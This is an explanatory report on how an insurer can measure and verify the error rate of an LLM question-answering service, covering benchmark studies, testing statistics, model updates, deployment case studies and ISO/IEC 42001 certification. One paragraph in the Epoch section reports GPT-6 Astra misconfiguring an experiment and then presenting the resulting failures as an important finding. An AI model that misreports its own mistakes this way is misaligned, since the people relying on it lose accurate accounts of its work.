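*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It tested two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on cases that required diagnosing the root cause of a fault. Moving from Luna to Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points. But the share solved in only some attempts fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so Sol's main advantage was reliability.

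The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, while the share of cases with mixed results tends to fall as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. An insurer that wants fewer contradictory answers will benefit from either kind of improvement. The second study also shows that a single test can mislead. One agent using Luna solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in its three attempts, a spread large enough to reverse a comparison with a rival.

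*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions that are easy for people. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule about letters, and ran 18 models six times on each question. From the six runs, they estimated how often a model would get the same question right four times in a row, and how often it would do so for all four questions in a family, which requires 16 right answers.

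| Model | Right per attempt | Four in a row if attempts were independent | Four in a row, measured | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 87.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 76.1% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 31.3% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's score hardly drops when all four attempts at a question must be correct, so nearly all its errors come from questions it consistently gets wrong. GPT-6 Luna scores much higher on this measure than it would if its attempts were independent, but it still answers many questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

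A model that failed one question in a family of related questions was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Given the correlations the researchers report for the twelve best models, 400 questions in families of four provide roughly as much information as 250 to 315 unrelated questions. The insurer therefore learns more from asking about a burst pipe in four different ways than from asking the same question four times.

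These percentages are not error rates for ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which the insurer's service does not use. The questions are not trivial, though, since individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right. In 8% of wrong answers, the model responded to the familiar version of a question and overlooked a changed detail or a false premise. This kind of error does seem relevant to insurance, because the model could overlook an unusual exclusion in a policy in the same way.

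Even a perfect score on the benchmark leaves some uncertainty. Several models answered at least one question correctly in all 136 families, but the researchers put the lower limit for that 100% score at 97.3%. They had a second model check the answers marked wrong and found that only about 3% of them might have been right. They did not report a similar check of the answers marked right, so any wrong answers that the grader accepted would have gone unnoticed.

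*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rephrasing questions without changing their meaning typically shifted overall accuracy by no more than 5%. This concealed considerable instability on individual questions, with some answers going from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. An insurer that looks only at the monthly error rate would not notice this instability.

The time horizon from the research organisation METR, another widely quoted measure, can easily mislead a buyer looking for reliability. Researchers record how long tasks take human experts, then estimate the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to a chosen level. The main chart uses 50%, as foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, so a model with a time horizon of ten hours is expected to fail about half of all tasks that take an expert ten hours. Another version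 uses 80%, which still allows one failure in five. The estimates are also uncertain. After METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. A longer time horizon is good evidence that a model can do harder work, but it does not help the insurer decide whether 99% of short answers about cover will be right.

### Why tests alone cannot establish very low failure rates

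The number of test questions needed grows in proportion to how rare the failure has to be. If the insurer also wants to show that the system reveals another policyholder's claim history in at most one answer in a million, it would need about 3 million answers with no such case. At 20,000 answers a month, collecting them from live use would take more than twelve years. The system could produce them much faster in a test, but a person who spent two minutes checking each one would need 100,000 hours.

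Butler and Finelli worked through the same problem for aircraft. For a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, they calculated an expected test time of 1,141,550 years with one copy of the system. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. They noted that a system needs much less time if it receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. At one input a month, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The insurer's service partly shares this advantage. But they also pointed out that each answer must be checked for correctness, which often takes longer than producing it.

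Finding and fixing errors does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system that testers had to test for 22 times the average interval between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Testers tend to find frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the system less.

They also calculated that, for someone with no other knowledge of the system, a period t₀ without failures implies a chance of t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) that a further period t will also be free of failures. If the two periods are equally long, the chance is one half. Applied to answers instead of hours, the formula gives an insurer that has seen 299 right answers in a row only an even chance that the next 299 will all be right, and about a 1.5% chance of a whole month without an error. These odds are compatible with the 1% claim, which allows 200 errors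 a month.

Other evidence, such as a simple design or a long record with similar products, can strengthen the case, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even the combination fell well short for the most demanding requirements. To prevent the disclosure of claim histories, the insurer would do better to give the system no access to other policyholders' records than to try to prove by testing that it never misuses them.

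A 1% limit is still worth testing. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that some people had used their argument to defend certification without such testing, and they denied having set a numerical limit for all systems. How much testing is feasible depends on the system and the budget. They added that cheaper computing had made much larger tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging answers now mattered more. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that measuring software reliability is practical in some cases, and that an organisation that merely follows a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce risk. Measurement is clearly practical for an insurer that needs 299 to 2,000 graded answers.

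### What a model update does to earlier evidence

A test result applies to the system that was tested. When the supplier replaces the model, the insurer's 1,000 graded answers become evidence about a system that policyholders no longer use. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software, arguing that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount and that only a long period of further use can restore confidence.

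Versions with similar names can differ considerably. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 got 85.7% of attempts right and Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4%. A buyer could not have known the size or direction of that change from the names. Results also depend on settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 16 right answers to a family of questions 67.6% of the time when allowed to reason at length, but only 35.3% of the time at low effort. If a supplier lowers this setting to save money, the insurer's evidence is out of date even though the model's name is the same. The researchers also had to leave out one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, because Google had withdrawn it and was redirecting requests to a newer version.

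An update that improves a model's average success rate can still make some answers worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 100 car insurance tasks. The average success rate rose from 47.9% to 56.5%. The observed success rate rose on 58 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 14. Many of the 86 changes were probably due to chance, since only 32 were statistically significant on their own.

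The supplier might argue that the next version will meet the 1% limit because every earlier version did. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and there is no other reason to trust or distrust it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After eight good versions, the ninth therefore has a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. Even this estimate is generous to the supplier, because the formula assumes that all versions come from the same process and that the insurer knows for certain that the first eight were good.

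Frequent updates also prevent the insurer from building up evidence. At 500 graded answers a month, it takes four months to collect the 2,000 answers that would support the claim with 12 errors among them. The insurer can combine the monthly samples only if the system stays the same. If the supplier changes the model every three months, the monthly samples for each version will total only 1,500, and the insurer will depend on its release tests.

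The insurer can reduce the work in those tests by giving the same 1,000 questions to the old and new versions and having staff grade only the answers in which the decision on cover has changed. Once staff have used particular questions to adjust the system, for example by correcting the policy texts or instructions, those questions will make the system look better than it is, and the insurer needs new ones.

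Asking a small fixed set of questions every day could reveal an unannounced update sooner than rerunning the release questions every month. *GardenBench* (2026) sends language models the same prompts at the same time each day to detect changes in their answers. A change is a reason to run the full test again, though a small set can easily miss a change that affects only houseboats.

There is little research on this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main subject, placing 105 under the agents' behaviour and only 14 under whether a validation stays valid over time.

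## What deployers have measured in practice

TVS Supply Chain Solutions UK, a logistics company, measured how often its staff used a language-model assistant and how quickly it replied, but published no error rate. In a pilot in Singapore, outside firms tested 17 AI applications, but the organisers chose not to collect the scores. The insurer can learn more from these cases about how to measure than about what error rate to expect.

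### Usage and answers at TVS

The TVS assistant, Sidekick, answers staff questions in Microsoft Teams. It searches the company's documents, code and website for the ten passages most similar to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *TVS Sidekick*). This design is called retrieval-augmented generation. It would also suit the insurer, whose system has to find the right policy wording before it can state what is covered.

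TVS was working towards ISO/IEC 42001 at the time, and the paper does not mention a certificate. The company began by comparing the standard's clauses with the management systems it already had for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment. It marked three areas for particular attention: AI risks, monitoring and measurement, and continuous improvement.

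It did not mark the clause on AI objectives. An existing management system can supply a procedure for setting objectives, but it will not contain a limit on Sidekick's wrong answers unless somebody adds one. TVS evaluated Sidekick mainly to learn how the assistant could best support different jobs in the company.

From March to June 2025 TVS recorded how staff used Sidekick. In March and April it also interviewed 24 members of its IT department.

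| Measure | Result | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | More than 500 in the first two months, more than 250 in the next two | Usage |
| Questions per conversation | Rarely more than five on average | Usage |
| Queries per person | 46 to 253 for the most active users, under 20 on average for occasional users | Usage |
| Type of question | Questions about company documents were the most common | Usage |
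| Response time | Rose to an average of 46 seconds on some dates | Speed |
| Interviews | 16 of 24 valued the search for information; 13 wanted more technical detail | Users' opinions of the answers |

Only the interviews covered the quality of Sidekick's answers. The complaint about technical detail came from developers, especially those working with an old programming language that has little documentation. TVS therefore learned where the answers were weak, but not what share of them were wrong.

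The usage figures are hard to interpret. Reyero Lobo and colleagues see continued use over the four months, but the number of prompts seems to have roughly halved. The novelty may have worn off, staff may have had fewer questions, or they may have stopped trusting the answers. Conversation length is ambiguous too. A policyholder who asks the insurer's system five questions in a row could be curious about her cover or struggling to get a clear answer.

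TVS could have measured errors, because Sidekick saves every question and answer. At five minutes each, staff could have graded about 750 answers in 63 hours. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe the usage figures as a starting point for other measures of performance and safety, and suggest adding a way for users to report poor answers. Starting with usage figures is reasonable for an internal tool that lists its sources beside each answer. The insurer has less excuse to delay measuring errors, because policyholders may act on an answer without checking it.

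### Singapore's tests of working applications

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot that paired companies deploying generative AI with specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 deployers and 16 testing firms took part. About half were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions.

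Each test had to cover a whole application that was live or intended to go live, and the tester had to be independent of the company that built or deployed it. The pilot covered technical testing and left out process compliance, which is the main subject of ISO/IEC 42001. The applications included a hospital's summaries of medical reports, a bank's draft emails to clients and an airport's public chatbot. Twelve of the 17 were for internal users, and the other five served customers or the public, as the insurer's service does. In 12 of the 17, a person checked or used the output before it took effect.

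Deployers chose which risks mattered most. Inaccuracy, including incomplete or unstable answers, was the most common, at 15 of the 17 applications. Breaches of sector rules and unsafe content followed, with nine each. The testers then needed something to count:

| Deployer | Application | What the tester measured |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered | Draft emails to wealth-management clients | Invented or contradictory statements; similarity of drafts produced from the same inputs |
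| Changi Airport | Public chatbot | Share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered |
| Tookitaki | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Whether amounts, dates, names and critical instructions were present and correct |
| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Differences in outcomes by sex and race |

All of these measures concern what the system produces, unlike the number of prompts at TVS. The insurer could adapt the first three with little change. For instance, it could check whether each answer gives the right excess and limit, and any exclusion that applies.

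The pilot has since become a continuing programme. IMDA and the foundation published the report and 17 case studies on 29 May 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025). They launched the pilot's successor on 7 July, according to the OECD's entry on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, and that 13 pairs of deployers and testers had presented new case studies. One of these covers a retail chatbot that answers customers only from approved company FAQs, which is similar to how the insurer uses its policy wordings.

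### The cost of test questions

Thirteen of the 17 pilot participants had trouble finding or producing relevant test data. No other difficulty affected more than five. The testers tried several sources of questions, each with its own drawbacks:

- **Past records.** Changi General Hospital had old medical reports, but people had to label some of them afresh before software could compare the results.
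- **Questions written by a language model.** For a road safety chatbot, the firm Verify AI generated questions from the document that the chatbot uses to answer. Questions made this way tend to stay within the document, whereas policyholders also ask about things their policy never mentions.
- **Altered questions.** The testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries from Tookitaki and introduced missing values, wrong numbers and faulty logic. This is a good test of robustness, but altered versions of one query are not independent questions.
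- **Invented users.** Guardrails AI defined types of airport visitor with the help of Changi Airport's staff, then generated large numbers of prompts for them. This can reveal rare failures, but the failure rate among invented visitors may be very different from the rate among real ones.

Testers could not use questions from live use during the pilot, and AI Verify Foundation notes that not every application keeps detailed enough records to supply them later. An insurer can avoid this problem by logging questions and answers from the first day, although it may have to remove personal details before an outside tester can see them.

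Most testers used a few hundred test cases, enough to find common faults but rarely enough to support a limit as low as the insurer's 1%. Many of the pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours. They spent much of that time deciding what to test and how, which left little for running the tests. A second test of the same application should therefore take less time.

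A tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. Buyers should not use the figure of about 10,000 from the report's guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, because that many prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure.

Grading also took a lot of work. Thirteen or fourteen of the tests used a language model as a grader, and about as many used human reviewers, often to check the automated grades. Leigh Bates of PwC, which sells testing services and has built graders of this kind, argues in another guest article that getting statistically meaningful results from human grading is nearly impossible. That may be true for a bank that has to check thousands of long documents against a dozen requirements, but it is too pessimistic for the insurer, whose staff could grade 1,000 short answers in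 about 33 hours at two minutes each.

### Disagreement over what counts as an error

Even with good questions, two competent testers can report different error rates for the same answers. Faithfulness, a common measure, compares an answer with the source text the system was given. AI Verify Foundation points out that some versions test whether the source supports the answer, while others test only whether the source contradicts it.

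Suppose the insurer's system tells a policyholder that her policy pays up to £5,000 for a burst pipe, but the stored text mentions burst pipes without giving a maximum payout. The answer fails the first version of the measure but passes the second. If such answers are common, the choice of version could determine whether the insurer meets its 1% limit.

Giving every fact equal weight can also make a score misleading. A summary can include nine facts out of ten and score 90%, but if the missing fact is the number of polyps found in a colonoscopy, a doctor may consider the whole summary useless. In the insurer's case, an answer might correctly describe the excess, the claims process and the deadline but wrongly say that the policy covers the damage. The insurer's definition handles this well because it counts any answer that misstates the cover as wrong, whatever else the answer gets right.

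The definition handles refusals less well because it does not count an unnecessary refusal as a wrong answer. If the system tells a policyholder to ask an adviser when the policy plainly covers her burst pipe, it has not misstated the cover. Changi Airport's chatbot had a separate measure for unnecessary refusals, and the insurer needs one too.

The right answer is sometimes hard to determine. In the successor programme, Resaro tested LawNet AI, which answers legal research questions for the Singapore Academy of Law. The tests covered correctness, reliability (which Resaro took to mean consistent answers to identical questions), leaks of the system's hidden instructions, and robustness to typing errors, synonyms and changes of tone. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* reports that small changes in how a legal question is framed can change the correct answer, and that newer decisions can supersede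 older case law.

Tests based on rewording can record an inconsistency even when a system's answers are all correct. "A pipe burst while we were away" and "a pipe burst while we were away for the winter" look like the same question, but many household policies restrict cover when a home has been empty for a long time, so the correct answers may differ. Somebody who knows the policies has to check that the reworded questions have the same answer. Resaro recommends giving each test question enough context to have a single clear answer. For the insurer, this means recording the policy, any optional extras and the date with each question.

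In another guest article in the pilot report, Shahul E.S. of the testing company Ragas advises graders to write down a reason for every grade. This takes time, but it lets the insurer see whether two graders disagree about the policy or only about what counts as an error.

### Access to the supplier's system

A tester who sees only final answers can count errors but may not be able to explain them. At Changi General Hospital, an application extracted facts from medical reports and then recommended follow-up care. The testing firm SoftServe first compared the final output with an expert's version. It then checked whether the extracted facts matched the expert's, and whether those facts led to the same recommendation when run through the medical guideline's decision tree. Ordinary software could do both added checks, so the test relied less on a language model as grader.

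The insurer could split its own test in the same way, checking first whether the system found the right policy text and then whether the answer follows from it. When customers with optional extras received wrong answers in November, the first check would have shown that the terms of the extras were missing from the stored texts. But the insurer can run this check only if its supplier reveals which text the system retrieved for each answer. In the pilot, four participants could not see enough of the application's intermediate steps, five had trouble with access or speed when connecting to it, and another five were limited by confidentiality, privacy or security.

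TVS avoided some of these problems by building Sidekick with its own staff. It had decided against outside integrators and product vendors because it thought they would make it less agile and innovative. As a result, it controls the search, the instructions to the model and the logs. An insurer that buys a finished service has to obtain the same access by contract, including permission for an outside firm to run tests. It should also ask for a separate test environment so that it can try a new model version before policyholders use it. At least two of the pilot's deployers gave their testers such an environment.

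Five of the 17 "deployers" in the pilot, including Tookitaki and MIND Interview, had built applications for their business clients to use. In the insurer's terms, these five are suppliers, and their tests do not replace a client's own.

### Which results become public

IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how deployers saw the risks, how testers designed the tests and what both sides found difficult. They did not ask for access to the test results, which probably made companies more willing to take part, since a poor score would stay private. But it also means that nobody can learn from the pilot report how often a typical customer service chatbot is wrong. Resaro's summary of the LawNet AI test likewise describes the risks and the lessons without giving scores.

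The insurer can still ask its supplier for such results privately, and should, because a supplier that took part in a programme like Singapore's can truthfully say that an independent firm tested its product even if the product did badly.

A published error rate or a publicised failure is evidence about a certified AI management system only if the certificate covered the AI system in question at the time. TVS reports no certificate, and the Singapore pilot did not assess management systems.

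### Benchmark scores and an organisation's own tasks

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models?* warns that a model with a strong score on a public leaderboard may still fail once a company connects it to its own data and adds search, safeguards or longer conversations. Buyers may still be drawn to choosing a model by its leaderboard position because there are so few results from real deployments.

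Models that lead a benchmark index can still fall short on one organisation's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

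In an earlier round, in October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave both models 65% on the tasks.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks in five areas, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, with no human help. With so few tasks and attempts, chance could explain part of any difference between two models. The insurer can run a much larger test because its questions are short.

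A score of 65% on these tasks is the average share of items that a model met on a checklist of what Epoch would expect from an employee, not the share of the work that was usable. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The insurer could produce a similarly misleading figure by giving each answer points for tone, clarity, speed and correctness, since an answer that wrongly denies cover might still score 75%.

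In the October round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. If the insurer's test software cut answers short in the same way, the insurer could reject a good system, so staff should read a sample of the failures before they trust the total.

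A model's rank also depends on the kind of work in the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, although they found it weak at software engineering. They chose fields in which they expect the most advanced models to matter most, and these do not include answering questions about household insurance.

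Before signing a contract, the insurer should therefore connect each model it is considering to its own policy texts and test them all on the same 1,000 questions. The models may differ little on questions about cover, in which case the insurer can choose on price. Kan and colleagues describe Claude Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive, and a cheaper model that stays within the 1% limit would serve policyholders just as well.

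## What auditors examine and what the certificate says

Besides testing the language model on its own questions, the insurer can look at the supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is based on a different kind of examination. Two standards govern this examination. ISO/IEC 17021-1, published by ISO (2015) and the IEC, applies to bodies that certify management systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, sets out the clauses of both side by side. Under these clauses, auditors must look for evidence that the supplier runs its management system as ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but they are not required to test the AI.

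### The certification cycle

A certificate normally lasts three years.

| Step | Timing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Before the audit | The client states the scope it wants, its outsourced processes and any consultancy it received |
| Stage 1 | First part of the initial audit | Auditors review documents and judge whether the client is ready |
| Stage 2 | Second part of the initial audit | Auditors evaluate whether the client has put the system into practice and whether it works |
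| Decision | After stage 2 | People who did not carry out the audit grant or refuse the certificate |
| Surveillance | At least once a calendar year; the first within 12 months of the decision | Auditors check parts of the system |
| Recertification | Third year, before the certificate expires | Auditors evaluate the whole system again |

If the insurer applied for its own certificate, the auditors would use stage 1 to review documents such as its AI policy, risk assessment and statement of applicability. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), slides from another accreditation body, they would also check whether the insurer is planning and performing internal audits and management reviews. Problems found in stage 1 can delay or cancel stage 2.

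The 1% limit should come up in Stage 2. According to IAS's summary of the clause, this stage covers how the client monitors, measures and reports its performance against its key objectives and targets. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires auditors to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures".

Auditors classify each nonconformity as major or minor. A major one affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and the certification body must verify that the client has corrected it before granting the certificate. For a minor one, the body only has to accept the client's plan to correct it. A newly certified company can therefore still have known faults in its management system.

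Surveillance audits are narrower than the initial audit, but each must cover complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and how well the system achieves the client's objectives. The insurer's system gives about 240,000 answers between yearly audits. The client must tell the certification body without delay about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard, such as new owners or major changes to its processes. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not list a new model version among its examples, so a supplier might reasonably decide that it need not report one. If the auditors asked about model changes at the next surveillance audit, they would learn of it then.

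The certification body must suspend the certificate if a client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or does not allow the yearly audits. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the client does not resolve the problem in time, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

### Interviews, records and samples

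ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to interview people, observe processes and activities, and review documents and records. At the insurer, an auditor might ask the head of customer service what the error limit is and who reports on it. She might then pick March from the year's records, see that staff found 9 wrong answers in 500, and trace the records from there to the outdated travel policy, the new rule on policy wordings and April's sample. She might also watch a staff member grade a few answers.

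This is a good way to find out whether the monthly routine exists and whether staff follow it. An insurer that had invented its records the week before would struggle to make the interviews, dates and logs agree. But the auditor would be checking that somebody graded the answers, and might not grade any herself.

The audit clauses of the two standards don't require the auditor to run the AI system or repeat a test. The strongest argument for requiring this is that a certification body must assess "sufficient objective evidence" before it decides, and that the audit has to cover effectiveness. If the insurer's graders were the same people who configured the system, or if their records looked too good, the auditor could doubt the 0.8% they reported. She could then ask for a new sample, or record a nonconformity because the insurer's method does not ensure the valid results that clause 9.1 of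 ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Either response would address the doubt without the auditor testing anything.

The auditor can do more, because the list of methods is open-ended. The certification body can also add a technical expert to the team, and the AIQI Consortium notes that such experts may help auditors assess whether an AI system meets evaluation criteria. A quick trial during the audit would prove little, however. If the auditor asked ten questions, a system with a 5% error rate would answer all of them correctly about 60% of the time.

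Auditors' samples also serve a different purpose from the insurer's. ISO/IEC 17021-1 calls for "appropriate sampling" of information and sets no sample size for records. An auditor who reads three months of records out of twelve is looking for signs that the process works, and cannot use those records to calculate an upper limit on wrong answers. A note in the standard states that an audit "is not a guarantee of 100 % conformity with requirements", and auditors must mention the sampling in both the closing meeting and the audit report.

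### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The general standard requires auditors to be competent but leaves most of the detail to the certification body. ISO/IEC 42006 is more specific. Under the text published by ISO and the IEC, each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four or more years of full-time practical work in IT or data protection, with at least a year of work related to AI
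- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- at least ten audit days, or three full management-system audits, within the past five years

The audit team as a whole must know all the controls in Annex A and the relevant AI technologies, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of monitoring and measurement. These requirements do not mention statistical testing by name, so a qualified auditor might not notice that a sample of 500 answers with 3 errors is too small to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%.

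A team leader normally needs supervised experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, presumably until the end of 2027, three ISO/IEC 27001 audits are enough, because few people had audited AI management systems when the rule appeared. Someone whose background is mainly in information security may therefore lead the audit of the insurer's supplier.

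A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not carry out their internal audits under any name. It can teach public courses if it keeps to generic information. During an audit, it can point out that the insurer's test contains no questions on optional extras, but it cannot recommend a particular testing tool. The ban on consulting addresses one conflict of interest, but the client still pays for the audit, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes as a potential threat to impartiality.

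Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 governs how long an audit takes. The certification body may divide the calculated time among the team but may not reduce the total, and it must schedule extra time for any evaluation of corrective actions. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, technical experts' time does not count towards the audit's duration, but ISO/IEC 42006 describes its audit times as relating to the audit team and any technical experts on site. If experts' hours do count, bringing in a data scientist leaves less time for the auditors.

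Before the audit, the certification body must ask the client which information is too confidential to show the auditors, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. The insurer might want to withhold graded answers because they contain policyholders' claim histories. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without the withheld information. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. Since the insurer's case for meeting its 1% limit depends on the graded answers, the certification body should probably insist on seeing at least a redacted sample. A buyer who reads the certificate will not learn what the client withheld.

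ISO/IEC 42006 also limits the client's freedom to choose a convenient scope. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the client's risk assessment covers connections to services partly outside the scope. The insurer could leave its supplier's model development out of scope, but it would still have to assess the risk that the supplier changes the model.

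### Three firms and the meaning of conformity

Suppose three other insurers each give 20,000 answers a month and apply for certificates. The table shows the true error rates, which Firm C cannot know.

| Firm | Limit on wrong answers | True error rate | What the firm does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | Measures the rate and records corrective action | Probably conforms |
| B | 20% | 19% | Measures the rate and meets its limit | Conforms, unless the limit contradicts its own policy |
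| C | 1% | 0.7% | Never measures | Does not conform |

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement. They therefore cannot record a high error rate as a nonconformity unless it shows that the firm has broken a clause of ISO/IEC 42001 or one of its own rules.

Firm A gives 800 wrong answers a month, far above its limit. But no clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to achieve every objective, and Firm A has taken corrective action, as clause 10.2 requires.

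An auditor could disagree on the basis of ISO/IEC 42006, whose audit objectives include "determining that the established AIMS objectives have been achieved". Read literally, this requirement would not be met by a firm at 4%. The audit report must also confirm that the auditors fulfilled the audit objectives, so a strict auditor could refuse to recommend a certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is less strict and requires auditors to determine whether the client can reasonably expect to achieve its objectives.

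The more lenient reading seems better. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements only for certification bodies, and auditors assess those bodies' clients against ISO/IEC 42001. "Determining that" may also be a loose way of writing "determining whether". If a single missed target ruled out a certificate, companies would have a strong reason to set easy targets, and the rules on corrective action would have little purpose.

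The auditors could still find against Firm A. Its own procedures are part of the audit criteria, so it fails to meet those criteria if the procedures forbid keeping a model in use above 1%. An auditor could also find a major nonconformity if the results raise significant doubt that "products or services will meet specified requirements". Firm A would then have to show that its correction works. If the certification body could not verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it would have to repeat stage 2 before recommending a certificate. If Firm A is still at 4% a year later with another corrective action on file, the surveillance auditors should conclude that its corrective action is ineffective.

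**Firm B** gives 3,800 wrong answers a month and meets its objective of an error rate no higher than 20%. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so an auditor cannot replace that limit with her own figure. She can check whether it is consistent with Firm B's AI policy, as Clause 6.2 requires. If the policy promises customers accurate information, a 20% limit is hard to defend. Auditors must also tell the client about inconsistencies between its policy, objectives and targets.

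She could also question the risk assessment, in which Firm B has to consider the consequences for individuals. If Firm B rated wrong advice about cover as severe but accepted 3,800 cases a month, she could ask which control treats that risk. A limit of 20% may be sensible if the system only drafts replies and an adviser checks each one before it goes out. If the answers go straight to policyholders, two auditors could well reach different conclusions, depending on how willing they are to question a risk that management has formally accepted. The law may also restrict what Firm B can tell its customers. The auditors consider whether the management system can ensure that the firm meets its legal requirements, but a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that the audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

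**Firm C** has the best system of the three but also the clearest nonconformity. Clause 6.2 requires it to monitor its objectives, and clause 9.1 requires it to keep evidence of the results, but it has no results. Its low error rate does not help, because neither the firm nor the auditor knows about it. The nonconformity looks major, since without measurements there is significant doubt that Firm C controls the process.

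Complaints are arguably too weak a substitute for grading answers to give valid results for this objective, though Firm C might reply that reading them every month counts as monitoring. An auditor who agrees could treat the lack of measurements as a minor nonconformity and accept a plan to begin grading, in which case Firm C would be certified before it had graded any answers.

According to the AIQI Consortium, a new company may be able to obtain certification before it is fully operational if its procedures, policies and governance are in place and it can show evidence of them. If Firm C had not yet answered any policyholders, it would have no answers to measure, and the auditor could only examine its plans.

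### What the certificate contains

The two standards prescribe the contents of the certificate. It must identify the client and its location, the standard and its edition, the scope, the certification body, the effective and expiry dates, and a unique code. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires an authorised person's signature, the version of the statement of applicability on which the certification is based, and a statement that the certificate does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. Auditdata's certificate includes this last statement.

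The supplier's certificate might therefore read, in part: "AI management system for the development and provision of language models to insurers, in accordance with statement of applicability version 3. This certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes and services." The certificate does not have to state the supplier's AI objectives, its error rates or the controls it has excluded, so Firms A and B could hold certificates with the same wording.

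If the supplier sends the insurer version 5 of its statement but the certificate names version 3, the insurer should ask what changed and whether the auditors have seen version 5. The supplier may have added controls since the audit, or dropped verification and validation.

The statement about labelling follows from a general rule that a client may not use a management-system mark on a product, or in any other way that could suggest the product conforms. The insurer therefore could not put the mark beside the box where policyholders type their questions. A supplier may not put it on a laboratory test report either, which prevents readers from trusting results because of a mark from a certification body that never checked them. Clients may state on packaging or in accompanying information that they have a certified management system, if they name the standard and the certification body and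 do not imply that the product is certified.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certification bodies to have insurance or an equivalent arrangement covering damage arising from non-compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, which, according to a note, "is not product liability". A certification body may use the certificate as part of a separate product certification, but that certification would need its own requirements for the product.

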